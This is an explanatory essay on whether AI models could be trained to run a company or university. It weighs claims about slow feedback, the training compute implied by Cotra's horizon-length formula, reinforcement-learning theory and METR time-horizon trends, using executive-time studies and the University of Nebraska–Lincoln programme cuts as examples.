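# Training AI to run a company or a university: data, compute and tacit judgement

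## What it means to run an organisation, and how AI models are trained to decide

Running an organisation means deciding, over years, how to use its money, staff and reputation, and answering to other people for the results. A chief executive does this for a company, and a president or chancellor does it for a university. Developers have trained AI models to do many of the smaller jobs inside such organisations, especially writing software, which raises the question of whether the same kinds of training could produce a model fit for the top job. Sceptics give two reasons for doubt. The data claim is that learning to run an organisation takes far more data and computing power than learning a narrow task. The tacit-judgement claim is that much of what guides a good leader is hard to write down as instructions and hard to learn from examples. Both claims depend on what leaders actually do, which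 researchers were slow to study.

### What chief executives and presidents do

In *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), Mintzberg complained that management scholars still relied on a fifty-year-old formula: managers plan, organise, coordinate and control. Earlier researchers had asked managers to record their activities in a diary, but managers could only tick categories the researchers had already thought of. Mintzberg instead observed five American chief executives for a week each, at a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a manufacturer and a technology company. He logged every meeting, call and piece of mail, and developed the categories as he went.

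The five executives worked 202 hours between them, including 120 in scheduled meetings and 44 at their desks. About half of all activities lasted less than nine minutes, and one eighteen-minute conversation between two people covered fifteen topics. Passing information back and forth took up 40 per cent of the time the executives spent talking to people, while strategy and negotiation together took up 21 per cent. Big decisions were thus a minor part of the week, and they came up amid a lot of talk about other things. In *Managerial Work*, Mintzberg sorted the job into ten roles under three headings: dealing with people, handling information and making decisions. Five people is a tiny sample, but a later study, *Mintzberg was Right!*, repeated the exercise with four top managers and supported the original in all important respects.

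Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School later collected far more data. Executive assistants coded their bosses' time in fifteen-minute blocks, day and night, for thirteen weeks, according to BloombergQuint's *CEOs Have to Go to Lots of Meetings*. The chief executives worked 62.5 hours a week on average. Associations Now's *CEOs Time-Strapped, Not Always Time-Savvy* (2018) adds that they had 37 meetings a week, which took up 72 per cent of their working time. The sample was again small and far from random, since all 27 participants had attended the researchers' own workshop for new chief executives and agreed to take part.

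In McKinsey's *How do CEOs manage their time?*, Nohria recalls that executives were most often surprised to learn how they divided their time, because they thought they spent a lot of it with customers and few did. Their explanations of why they made a particular decision probably deserve at least as much caution as their estimates of their time, and such explanations are a good part of what anyone could give an AI model to learn from.

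Neither study measured whether the executives decided well. Mintzberg quotes this objection from another researcher, David Marples, who pointed out that counting hours measures only what a manager puts in.

University presidents have a similar job but answer to more people. The American Council on Education's *American College President* (2023), a survey of 1,075 American presidents, notes that most have no shareholders. They answer directly to a governing board or the head of a university system, and also to faculty, staff, students, the local community and governments. They work under shared governance, in which faculty take part in decisions. Shields (2017) found that presidents of Oklahoma's public comprehensive universities spent the most time on budgets, followed closely by fundraising, and that few had a background in either. *Perspectives on Time Commitment to Fundraising by Community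 College Presidents* (Gearhart and Miller, 2018) reports that community college presidents spend up to 30 per cent of their working month on fundraising and related work.

The work done in those hours requires judgement. Birnbaum (1986), in *Leadership and Learning*, gives examples of the questions presidents face: which of two candidates would make the better dean, how far to trust the head of the faculty union, and what will happen if money moves from faculty salaries to keeping students enrolled. Presidents often leave before the answers are known. Those in the American Council on Education's survey had been in post for 5.9 years on average, down from 8.5 in 2006, and 55 per cent planned to leave within another five.

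### Entering a market, closing a department

A hypothetical company sells payroll software in one country and is considering selling it in the country next door. It can stay out, open its own office there, buy a local firm, license the product to a partner, or run a small trial first. The decision affects shareholders, whose money is at stake, and the people it would hire abroad, who would lose their jobs if it pulled out. It also affects existing customers, who may wait longer for help while the engineers rebuild the product for foreign tax rules. Costs start in the first month. Sales might start within half a year, but the company learns whether customers stay only when their first contracts come up for renewal, and a profit could take several years. By then a rival may have cut its prices, or the tax law may have changed. The most obvious measure of success is whether the company earns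 more than it would have by investing the same money at home. But a chief executive might also enter the market to keep a competitor busy, and accept a small loss.

The university's decision has a real case behind it. In September 2025 Rodney Bennett, chancellor of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, proposed to take $27.5 million out of the budget, partly by closing six academic programmes. The options appear in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Final Budget Reduction Plan*. The university could close a department outright. It could merge two, as it did with entomology and plant pathology, saving $1 million and keeping all their degrees. It could set a college a target and let the college find the money, which is how architecture saved two programmes from Bennett's original list. It could pay professors to leave, or cut administrators, or take about 1 per cent off every state-funded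 budget. The final plan used all of these, and kept four closures:

| Department | Yearly saving | Full-time posts cut | Academic Planning Committee's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Atmospheric Sciences | $1.85 million | 13 | Keep |
| Educational Administration | $1.69 million | 15.5 | Close |
| Statistics | $1.75 million | 12 | Keep |
| Textiles, Merchandising and Fashion Design | $1.45 million | 11 | Close |

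Statistics is the most instructive of the four, because other departments depend on it. The plan reserves some money for a new unit that would teach statistics courses and advise researchers across the university, so some of the department's work would continue after it closed. The people affected include the twelve people who hold posts there, students partway through a degree, researchers elsewhere on campus who need a statistician, and employers in the state.

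The governing board, called the regents, approved the closures on 5 December 2025. More than 100 people had spoken against the cuts, and a motion to delay failed on a 4–4 tie, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Regents vote to eliminate four programs at UNL* (2025). The programmes stopped admitting students the next day, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Academic Program Elimination Information*. Other effects were still appearing the following autumn. In August 2026 the regents eliminated more programmes, with finances still tight, as DaSilva (2026) reported in *NU regents eliminate programs and approve budget increase request, amid financial pressures*. In September the American Association of University Professors objected to the faculty cuts and urged a prestigious group of research universities not to readmit Nebraska–Lincoln, which the group had expelled in 2011,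 according to Moody (2026) in *AAUP Urges AAU to Reject Nebraska*. The closures' effects on the university's research and recruitment won't be clear for years, and even then they will be open to argument.

People at the University of Nebraska disagreed about what would count as success. The administration's standard was long-term sustainability, as the title of the university's *Regents approve program cuts to position NU for long-term sustainability* (2025) shows, and Bennett argued that expenses had exceeded revenue for years. Higher Ed Dive, a trade news site, reported the faculty's objection that the plan counted gross savings and ignored what the programmes earned. Educational Administration brought in $1.2 million a year in tuition and had $3.6 million in active outside grants, and the faculty calculated that closing it would lose the university up to $27,330 a year. The faculty senate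 had already voted 60 to 14 for Bennett's removal.

### How a software bug differs

A programmer, by contrast, might get a report that a program crashes when a user enters a date in the wrong format. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a paper that tests AI models on running a simulated start-up, says that in short tasks like this the model gets a clear goal, acts briefly and soon finds out how it did. Here are the three decisions side by side.

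| | Fixing the bug | Entering the market | Closing the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of feedback | Minutes | Months for sales, years for profit | Months for the budget, years for research and reputation |
| Past cases | Very many, with the fix attached | Many across all firms, few that closely match | A handful at any one university |
| Noise | Low: a test usually gives the same answer each time | High: rivals, exchange rates, the economy | High: enrolment trends, state funding |
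| Clarity of the goal | High: the crash stops and the other tests still pass | Fair: profit, but over how long? | Low: the parties disagree |
| Knowledge written down | Most of it: code, error report, tests | Some: market figures, contracts, forecasts | Some: budgets, enrolments, committee reports |

The contrast is one of degree. Some bugs appear once a month and nobody can reproduce them, and a fix can pass all the tests and still break something nobody thought to test. And a company can learn something from a trial within weeks.

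Mintzberg's notes show some of what is missing from the last row. A manager who asks a colleague, "What do you think of Martin for the job?" may want advice, or may want Martin to hear about it. A subordinate who says "look at this layout" may be seeking permission, so that nobody can complain later. Mintzberg classified each conversation by purpose, and he used the stated purpose unless a different one was obvious. So even a trained observer who could question the executive at the end of each day mostly recorded stated purposes, and minutes and emails are likely to reveal less about what people intended.

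### Three ways to train a model

An AI model makes every decision using a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each situation. In a trained model, the policy is encoded in the weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Training methods differ in what they adjust the weights to achieve.

In pretraining, the model reads part of a document and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that really came next, so a confident right guess is penalised very little and a confident wrong one heavily. The training program then shifts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a huge collection of text. If the collection includes the chancellor's plan, the faculty's fact sheet and the news reports, the model gets better at continuing all of them. Asked whether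 to close the statistics department, it can write a fluent case for closure in the administration's style or against it in the senate's, and it can suggest a merger because other universities have written about theirs. But pretraining never scores a closure by how it worked out, so the model learns about results only from what people later wrote about them.

Imitation learning trains a model on examples that pair the information an expert had with the choice they made, raising the probability that the model makes the same choice. Here the input would be the file on the statistics department, covering enrolments, costs, grants and the state's needs, and the recorded choice would be Bennett's decision to close it. But the Academic Planning Committee considered the same department and advised keeping it, so the developers would first have to decide whom to copy. They would also need many such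 files from many universities. The model would be trained to match the expert's choice whether or not that choice turned out well.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called an episode, and receives a number at the end, called the reward. Training makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely. This is easy for the bug, because the developers can let the model try thousands of fixes, run the tests on each, and give a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. For the department, an episode might run from the first budget warning to an assessment five years later, in a simulated university or a real one. The model might close statistics in one episode and merge it with mathematics in another, and make hundreds of smaller decisions in both. If the merger scores higher, training still has to identify which of those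 decisions caused the difference. This is the problem of credit assignment, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "effective horizon length" is an attempt to measure how much experience a model needs to overcome it.

Someone also has to choose the reward. Closing Educational Administration scores $1.69 million a year if the reward is gross savings, but slightly below zero if it is the faculty's net figure. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the model towards closure under the first reward and away from it under the second.

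Developers normally combine the methods. They pretrain a model first, then use imitation and reinforcement learning to shape how it uses what it has learned. A model put in charge of a university would therefore already have been trained on a lot of text about universities, and both claims are about what it would still lack.

### The two claims as premises

The data claim runs as follows.

1. The results of an organisation's important decisions arrive months or years later, so each complete attempt is slow to score.
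2. Many other causes affect those results, so a single result is weak evidence about the decision.
3. Few past decisions closely resemble the one at hand.
4. Skill gained on short tasks with quick feedback does not transfer well enough to make up for this.
5. Therefore learning to run an organisation takes far more data and compute than learning a narrow task.

The claim about tacit judgement rests on its own premises. For instance, a fast and faithful simulator of a university would remove the long wait for results, but it would not get unwritten knowledge written down.

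1. Leaders who decide well rely partly on tacit knowledge: things they know and use but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words.
2. The records from which a model could learn leave much of this knowledge out.
3. Copying experts' recorded choices does not recover it, because the same choice can rest on good grounds or bad ones.
4. Nobody can state the goal of "running it well" precisely enough for a score to take the place of judgement.
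5. Therefore the judgement involved is hard to specify and hard to learn from examples.

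## Slow feedback and the compute needed for training

Few people would dispute the data claim's first premise, that an organisation's important decisions are slow to score. The next step, from slow results to training that needs a lot of compute, requires an argument, because a computer that is only waiting does almost no computing. The best-known version of this step is in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train a single model with that effect, using the human brain as a rough guide to the model's size. Cotra was most uncertain about a quantity called the effective horizon length.

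### Cotra's formula

In effect, training tries small changes to a model's weights and keeps the ones that help. Effective horizon length is the amount of experience the model must process, on average, to tell with a given confidence "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance". The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces the full definition, which lists several things that lengthen the horizon: consequences that take time to play out, infrequent scores, noisy or biased stand-in scores, randomness in the consequences, and rare but important situations.

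So delay is different from effective horizon length. A model that approves loans in a minute could have a very long horizon if one loan in a million can bankrupt the bank, while a year-long task could have a short one if informative interim scores arrive every day.

Cotra measured the horizon in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of material a person processes in a second, which for a language model is three or four words, according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. A horizon of one year would require processing about 100 million words for each test of whether a change helped.

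In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra framed the issue as what counts as one data point. It could be a single word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a maths problem before checking the answer. At the extreme, it could be an animal's whole life, with the outcome being whether the animal reproduced.

The estimate multiplies four things together:

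training compute ≈ F × H × K × P^α

| Symbol | Meaning | Cotra's central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Operations (single additions or multiplications) the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| H | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | Anywhere from 1 to 10⁹ |
| P | Number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| K and α | Constants that turn a parameter count into a number of data points | 1,700 and 0.8, in a worked example |

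To get F, Cotra started with an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly one each time a synapse fires. She multiplied this by ten, reasoning that things people design tend to be less efficient than things that evolved. P is calculated from F, using the few dozen operations per parameter per second that neural networks in 2020 typically performed when running at human speed. The number of data points is K × P^α, and each is one horizon long. Since α is below 1, a model ten times as large needs only about six times as many data points.

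Cotra's worked example was a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. It had a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, somewhere between a bee and a mouse. The formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (The printed sum has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives the printed total.)

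### From one second to one year

With Cotra's central values, K × P^α is 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. At 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, each second of horizon requires 6.5 × 10³⁰ operations. If F, K and P stay fixed while H rises, the totals are as follows.

| Effective horizon | Subjective seconds | Training compute, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 1 | 6.5 × 10³⁰ |
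| One day | 8.6 × 10⁴ | 5.6 × 10³⁵ |
| One quarter | 7.9 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10³⁷ |
| One year | 3 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10³⁸ |

At Cotra's optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, training the one-second model would have cost $65 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Training the one-year model would have cost thirty million times as much.

Cotra's own totals are somewhat lower, because Cotra used a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single value. The medians were 10³¹ operations for short horizons (a second to 17 minutes), 3 × 10³⁴ for medium ones (up to about twelve days) and 10³⁸ for long ones (nine hours to 32 years). CeSIA reports that Cotra gave these estimates weights of 15, 30 and 20 per cent respectively, and divided the rest among estimates made in other ways.

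Cotra based the case for long horizons on learning efficiency, not on how slowly companies produce results. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Existing models learned far less efficiently. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing model, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while professional players need a few years. People presumably got this ability from evolution, which gets feedback once a generation. The argument is relevant to chief executives, who may come from another industry and have to learn the new one within months. But it relies on how evolution happened to produce the ability, and Cotra offered it only as a default.

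In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos of the research group Epoch AI examined the hypothesis that the compute needed to learn a task rises in direct proportion to the task's horizon length, and applied it to running a company. Balancing a pole on your hand gives feedback in under a second, while running a company gives it after months or years, so the company's horizon could be up to 100 million (10⁸) times longer. This fits the table above, since a year is about 10⁸ times a third of a second. If a model of a given size could learn to balance the pole in one hour on one chip, the hypothesis implies that it would need about 11,000 years on the same chip to learn to run the company.

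Every row of the table has the same number of data points, so with a horizon of one year, the formula requires 650 trillion separate years of experience. No economy contains that many companies, so nearly all of that experience would have to be simulated, at far above human speed. *Beyond The Last Horizon* similarly argues that developers can't have a model in a data centre practise founding a company or fighting a war a billion times a day.

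### Noise in long episodes

One reason to believe that long horizons increase the compute needed for training is that longer episodes make estimates of the gradient noisier. The gradient is the direction in which reinforcement learning shifts the weights, and the training program estimates it from a sample of episodes. Villalobos gives this noise as the main reason why tasks with longer horizons need proportionally more samples.

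In a simplified case, a model makes T decisions in an episode, and chance adds variance σ² to the final score after each one. The trainer compares two versions of one decision, the better of which adds δ to the score. After n episodes with each version, the difference between the two average scores has variance 2Tσ²/n. For δ to be twice the standard error, n has to be 8Tσ²/δ². If δ equals σ, eight episodes of each version are enough when an episode contains one decision. With a hundred decisions it takes 800 episodes of each, and each episode is a hundred times longer, so the total experience needed rises ten-thousandfold. By this reckoning, Cotra's formula, in which compute rises only in proportion to H, underestimates the compute needed.

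Experiments have found an even smaller penalty for long horizons. According to *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, the number of samples a model needed was the sum of a fixed part, which depended on the task, and a part proportional to the horizon. If the fixed part equals the number of samples added by 1,000 steps of horizon, going from one step to 1,000 only doubles the samples needed, but going from 1,000 to a million multiplies them by 500. The experiments did not account for sparse rewards, and a company's rewards are very sparse, so the real penalty could be larger.

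More data does not always overcome the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from a fixed record of past attempts. A developer training a model on a company's archives would be in the same position. Many existing algorithms levelled off well below the best possible score on hard tasks, even with up to a thousand times the usual amount of data. The paper attributes this mainly to the tasks' long horizons.

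### One bit per episode

The other reason concerns information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford calculates how much information a model gets from its training. Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. GPT-4 chooses among about 100,000 tokens, and identifying one takes about 16 bits of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A model that has already trained for a while can partly predict the next token, so each token in pretraining gives it only about 3 bits of new information.

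Reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task provides at most one bit of information per episode, and only at the end. It reaches one bit only if the model passes half the time. For a pass rate p, the information is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which falls to 0.08 bits when p is 1 or 99 per cent.

To turn this into bits per hour, assume a model that processes 100 tokens a second, or 360,000 an hour.

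| Kind of training | Tokens per score | Most the model can learn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | About 1,080,000 bits |
| A hard maths problem | 10,000 | 36 bits |
| A software task that takes a person an hour and a half | 1,000,000 | 0.36 bits |
| A year of running a company without a break | 3 billion | 0.0001 bits |

The first three rows use Ord's token counts, and the company row is an extrapolation. Running many companies in parallel would provide more bits per hour but use proportionally more compute. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who observed that a model training on month-long projects would learn only one bit from each.

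These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A score with many grades could carry up to 32 bits, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. The company's owners want to know whether it survived, but much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use to anyone.

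Progress since 2024 suggests that the few bits of information models get from reinforcement learning are unusually valuable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time the leading developers turned to reinforcement learning. Ord's explanation is that this training makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds less breadth. That is a drawback for a job as varied as a chief executive's.

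Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare more reinforcement learning with more compute each time someone uses the model. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute in use typically took 10,000 times as much in training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind this is thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. The low information per token does not by itself explain diminishing returns. A constant penalty of 10,000 raises the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor, so returns diminish only if the penalty grows as training goes on.

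### What the theory proves

The calculation with T decisions implied that longer episodes require more training for two reasons: the model needs more episodes, and each one takes longer. Theorists have shown that the number of episodes need not increase much. In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that it must grow at least in proportion to episode length. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm for which the number of episodes grows only as a small power of the logarithm of their length. If episodes go from a thousand steps to a million, the logarithm doubles and the proven upper limit on the number of episodes rises at most eightfold.

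The algorithm achieves this by reusing records. Suppose a university has recorded what happened each time it froze hiring while enrolment was falling. It can use those records to work out how any other policy that includes the same step would have performed, without trying that policy from start to finish. The algorithm draws up a long list of policies, at least one of which must be close to the best, and scores them using the shared records. It runs a new episode only when there are too few records to simulate a policy reliably.

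The proof needs several assumptions, and a university breaks the main ones:

- The world has a finite list of situations and actions, and a given action in a given situation always has the same odds of leading to each result. A hiring freeze in 2026 would have to work as it did in 2006.
- The algorithm can recognise which situation it is in.
- Rewards are never negative, and the total for an episode is at most 1, however long it lasts. This makes short and long episodes comparable, but it also means that the model only has to come within a fixed fraction of the best total.

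The number of situations causes the most trouble. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a university can distinguish a billion situations, and the limit that Wang and colleagues proved contains the fifth power of that number. Better algorithms may need far fewer episodes, but the minimum is proportional to the number of situations times the number of actions, divided by the square of the permitted error. With a billion situations, ten actions and an error of 0.1, that minimum is around a trillion episodes. Neural networks avoid this problem by treating similar situations alike, and the theorem does not cover them.

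Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed the logarithm too. The number of episodes in their result does not depend on episode length, but it grows exponentially with the number of situations. They point out that any algorithm still needs a number of steps at least proportional to episode length.

The two theorems are encouraging about the number of episodes that long tasks require, but Cotra's formula already puts that number at K × P^α, which does not depend on H. Compute rises with H in the formula because each episode is longer, and neither proof changes that. The theorems are therefore evidence against the ten-thousandfold penalty in the simplified case, but not against Cotra's milder one.

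### Scoring before the end

A better objection to the premise is that decisions can be scored before the episode ends. For example, if the payroll company from the previous section knows from experience that customers who use the product in their first month tend to renew, it can give the sales team's decisions in its new market a provisional score after a month instead of waiting three years.

A model can learn to make such predictions itself through reinforcement learning. A value estimate is a prediction, made partway through an episode, of the score at the end. Once the model has a good estimate, it can credit each decision with the change in the prediction that followed. In Q-learning, a common way to learn value estimates, the training program adjusts each estimate to agree with the one a step later. Information about the final result therefore passes backwards one step at a time, and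 so do any errors. *Q-learning is not yet scalable* argues that existing algorithms do not work well on problems with more than about 100 meaningful decision steps. A chief executive with 37 meetings a week would pass 100 steps in three weeks, counting only one step per meeting.

People can also supply the interim scores. Cotra noted that overseers who understand which behaviour leads to good results later can reward it immediately, much as parents approve of a child doing homework. This shortens the horizon only to the extent that the overseers are right, and in Nebraska the administration and the faculty could not agree on whether a closure would save money.

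Most of what a leader has to learn may also be short-horizon, with only a little that takes years. Cotra illustrated this with a body that is hard to control and a reward that comes only after moving left for 10,000 steps. Almost all the learning is in how to move at all, which gives feedback at once. Very little is in learning to go left, where feedback takes 10,000 steps. If N data points have a horizon of 1 and M have a horizon of 10,000, the average horizon is (N + 10,000M) / (N + M). With 9,900 of the first kind and 100 of the second, the average is about 100.

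OpenAI's model for the video game Dota reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, although games lasted about 20. Its very strong fighting seems to have made up for mediocre overall strategy. A company with superb pricing, hiring and customer service might also get away with a mediocre strategy for a good while.

The compute needed depends heavily on the mix of horizons in the training data. If 1 per cent of the data must have a horizon of a year, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, and the compute is at least a hundredth of what it would be if all the data had a one-year horizon. Cotra also tried a scheme in which a share q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and nobody knows what value would be right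 for running a company.

For some decisions, slow feedback adds little to the compute needed for training. If a model spends forty hours deciding whether to enter a market and then does nothing until the results come in three years later, training needs compute only for those forty hours of work and any simulation of the market. In the real world, training must still wait the three years. But a chief executive keeps making decisions during that time, so this helps with single decisions more than with the whole job.

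All of this makes the horizon of a real job very hard to estimate. Villalobos considered two methods. One is to train many models of different sizes on the task and fit a curve. Expert teams have tried this on much simpler tasks and got widely different exponents, many of which Villalobos suspects are wrong. The other is to estimate the length of the task's feedback loops by reasoning about the task. For running a company, that probably gives too high a figure, because people learning to do it get much of their feedback in far less than months. Methods such as transfer from other tasks and a curriculum of gradually harder ones further reduce the compute needed. Villalobos's conclusion, which he called weak, was that the hypothesis may well hold for direct training but can't be used to make useful estimates of compute. The eight orders of magnitude are therefore best read as an upper limit.

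### The forecast and the record

Cotra's report also forecast when someone could afford the training, with a central estimate in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the report's assumptions with later data. The report assumed that "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

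Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected training efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but it tripled each year. The 2020 estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and Cotra said at the time that this part of the model had received the least thought. The rate may be even higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.

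Jared Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even 10²⁶ is 100,000 times less than Cotra's median for short horizons and a trillion times less than the median for long ones. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

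The gap is much smaller than it looks, because Cotra's totals assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for six years, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would be equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. If it grew sixfold every year, they would be equivalent to 5 × 10³⁰, which is half of the short-horizon median. The long-horizon median would still be 20 million times larger than that.

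The record shows that the forecast's assumption about algorithms was wrong and that raw operations are not a good guide to what a model can do. The estimate for long horizons could still be right. Cotra was estimating the compute needed to train a model that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, and no model has done that yet with any amount of compute.

It is also hard to use the record to test whether compute rises with the horizon. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, using Cotra's constants and ratio of operations to parameters, the formula gives 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at 2020 efficiency, for each second of horizon. If efficiency tripled every year, a 2026 training run of 10²⁶ operations would be enough for a horizon of six minutes. If efficiency rose sixfold every year, the same run would be enough for more than six hours. The efficiency figures may even include gains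 from some of the tricks for shortening the horizon, in which case adjusting for efficiency would mean assuming part of what is being tested.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes more firmly that short horizons are already ruled out, because models can do tasks that take people hours and have not transformed the economy. But this relies on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon measures how much experience it takes to learn from a change. A model could learn mostly from feedback that arrives within seconds and then complete a task that takes a day. If that is how today's models gained their abilities, it is evidence for short-horizon training and against the data claim.

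The post is more persuasive when it argues that the choice of horizon matters less than it seems while effective compute grows this fast. Going from a horizon of one second to one of a year multiplies the compute needed for training by 30 million. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would make up that factor in about thirteen years, and growth of 10.7-fold in about seven. This addresses only the compute half of the data claim, because a real company will still take a year to produce a year's results. Cotra told AXRP that a shortage of data and training environments could hold transformative AI back even after the computing became affordable.

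## Whether skill at short tasks carries over to running an organisation

A shortage of practice at running whole companies would hold AI back only if models need such practice, and people seem to manage without it. Many new chief executives have never run a company. But they can already read accounts, question an expert, negotiate, plan, and notice when a plan is failing, and they learned much of this on tasks that gave feedback within minutes or months. Likewise, few of the Oklahoma presidents Shields studied came to the job with a background in budgets or fundraising.

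Models might take the same route, and this possibility is the strongest objection to the data claim. Pretraining gives a model the written history of far more companies than any executive has read about. Reinforcement learning on short tasks can then teach it to plan, use tools, check its work and recover from mistakes. If those skills transfer, the model would have little left to learn at the payroll company itself, and could learn it in its first months there. The claim's first three premises, that results are slow, noisy and unlike past cases, could still be true, but they would matter little because nearly all the training data in Cotra's formula would have a short horizon.

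The comparison with people is too favourable to models in some respects. New chief executives have usually spent decades in smaller jobs, where they had to deal with the results of year-long projects, so they did not learn only from short tasks. Boards also pick a few people from many candidates and dismiss some who do badly, so chief executives' skill may come partly from selection rather than learning. A developer could select among models in the same way, but would first need to see how each one performed at something close to the job.

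### Task length, learning and delay

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

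chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a one-half chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

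For the payroll company's decision about the foreign market, the time horizon, Cotra's effective horizon length and the delay before results arrive are all different.

| Quantity | What it measures | For the market decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon needed | Working time a skilled person would take | About 40 hours |
| Effective horizon length | Experience a model must process to tell whether a small change to it helped | Unknown, and shorter if early sales predict renewals |
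| Feedback delay | Calendar time until the result is in | Up to three years |

If a model trained only on quick feedback reached a time horizon of 40 hours, that would be the kind of transfer the objection depends on. But METR can tell that a model has completed a 40-hour programming task by running tests on the result, while no test can show whether the advice in a 40-hour market study was right.

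### What METR found

In METR's newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

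Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear instructions and, usually, automatic scoring. It gives the people it tests little background, so a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

Measurements at this length are rough. In March 2026 the leading model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. In January Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March already felt that this was much too low. The November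 figure of 27 hours is close to the January prediction, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, a possibility the reanalysis did not test.

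### From 27 hours to a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours. An increase of that size takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach one-year tasks after 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of this kind, has had to defend them. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project mentions the accusation that it relies too heavily on extending straight lines on graphs, and replies that a straight line is a good place for a forecast to start. It is a start that depends a lot on the inputs:

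| Assumption | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures as reported | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| True horizon 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 27 months |
| Growth falls to threefold a year | 27 hours | 7.6 months | 47 months |
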